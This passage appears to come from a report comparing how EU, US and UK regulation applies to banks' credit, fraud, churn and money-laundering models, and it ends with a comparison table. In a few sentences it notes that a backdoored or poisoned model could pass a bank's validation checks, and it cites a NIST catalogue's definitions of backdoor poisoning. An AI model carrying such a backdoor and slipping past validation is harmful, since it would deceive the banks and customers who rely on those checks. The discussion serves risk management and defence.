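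The requirement in Article 15 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. The original date was 2 August 2026. A bank that builds its own credit model counts as the provider and must meet the requirement itself. A bank that uses a high-risk system must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to investigate a loan that defaults after a year.

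In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance on 17 April 2026. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model-risk management.

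The guidance bases oversight on a model's purpose and on how much business depends on it. Validation includes reviewing the model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use, but a backdoored model could pass all three checks. The regulators also expect banks to understand and monitor models from suppliers, even when the supplier keeps its code and data secret.

The guidance excludes generative AI, but it is unclear whether that exclusion applies to a generative language model fine-tuned to classify payments. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The bulletin also withdraws older guidance on models for credit scoring and money-laundering checks, so banks that cite those documents in their policies need to update the policies.

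The UK has kept its 2023 principles. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) only clarified them. The principles apply to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, and other firms may follow them voluntarily. They require an independent review of the development data, which could include the audit tests, but they don't mention poisoning.

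The FCA has added examples of good practice without making new rules, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The examples include clear routes for raising concerns and meaningful human oversight. Firms should also stress-test their systems and keep fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). In November 2026, UK regulators proposed further guidance on detecting, responding to and recovering from cyberattacks. The proposal was still under consultation when A&O Shearman described it, and it would not create new rules either.

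The 2025 attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary, but banks and suppliers can use its definitions of backdoors and other kinds of poisoning in their contracts. A supplier who promises to test for "backdoor poisoning" as the catalogue defines it can't later claim that an ordinary accuracy test was enough.

The table shows where each kind of model probably falls. The US and UK entries are inferences from general principles, because neither country's guidance ranks these four uses.

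| Model | EU AI Act | US guidance | UK principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | Not on the high-risk list | Often low importance, so the bank may only need to list and monitor it | On the bank's list of models, usually in a low-risk tier |
| Fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring entry | More oversight as the possible loss grows | Usually a higher tier |
| Consumer credit | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | High importance if it decides much of the bank's lending | High tier |
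| Money laundering | Not listed for a bank's own checks | Higher risk, because it helps meet a legal requirement | Usually a higher tier |

The Prudential Regulation Authority applies its principles to every model that informs a business decision, including churn models and models from suppliers. If a bank starts using a churn score to decide which customers can borrow more, the model may become part of a creditworthiness assessment and so count as high-risk in the EU. The bank should reassess the model before making that change, because the controls suited to a £50 offer would no longer be enough.
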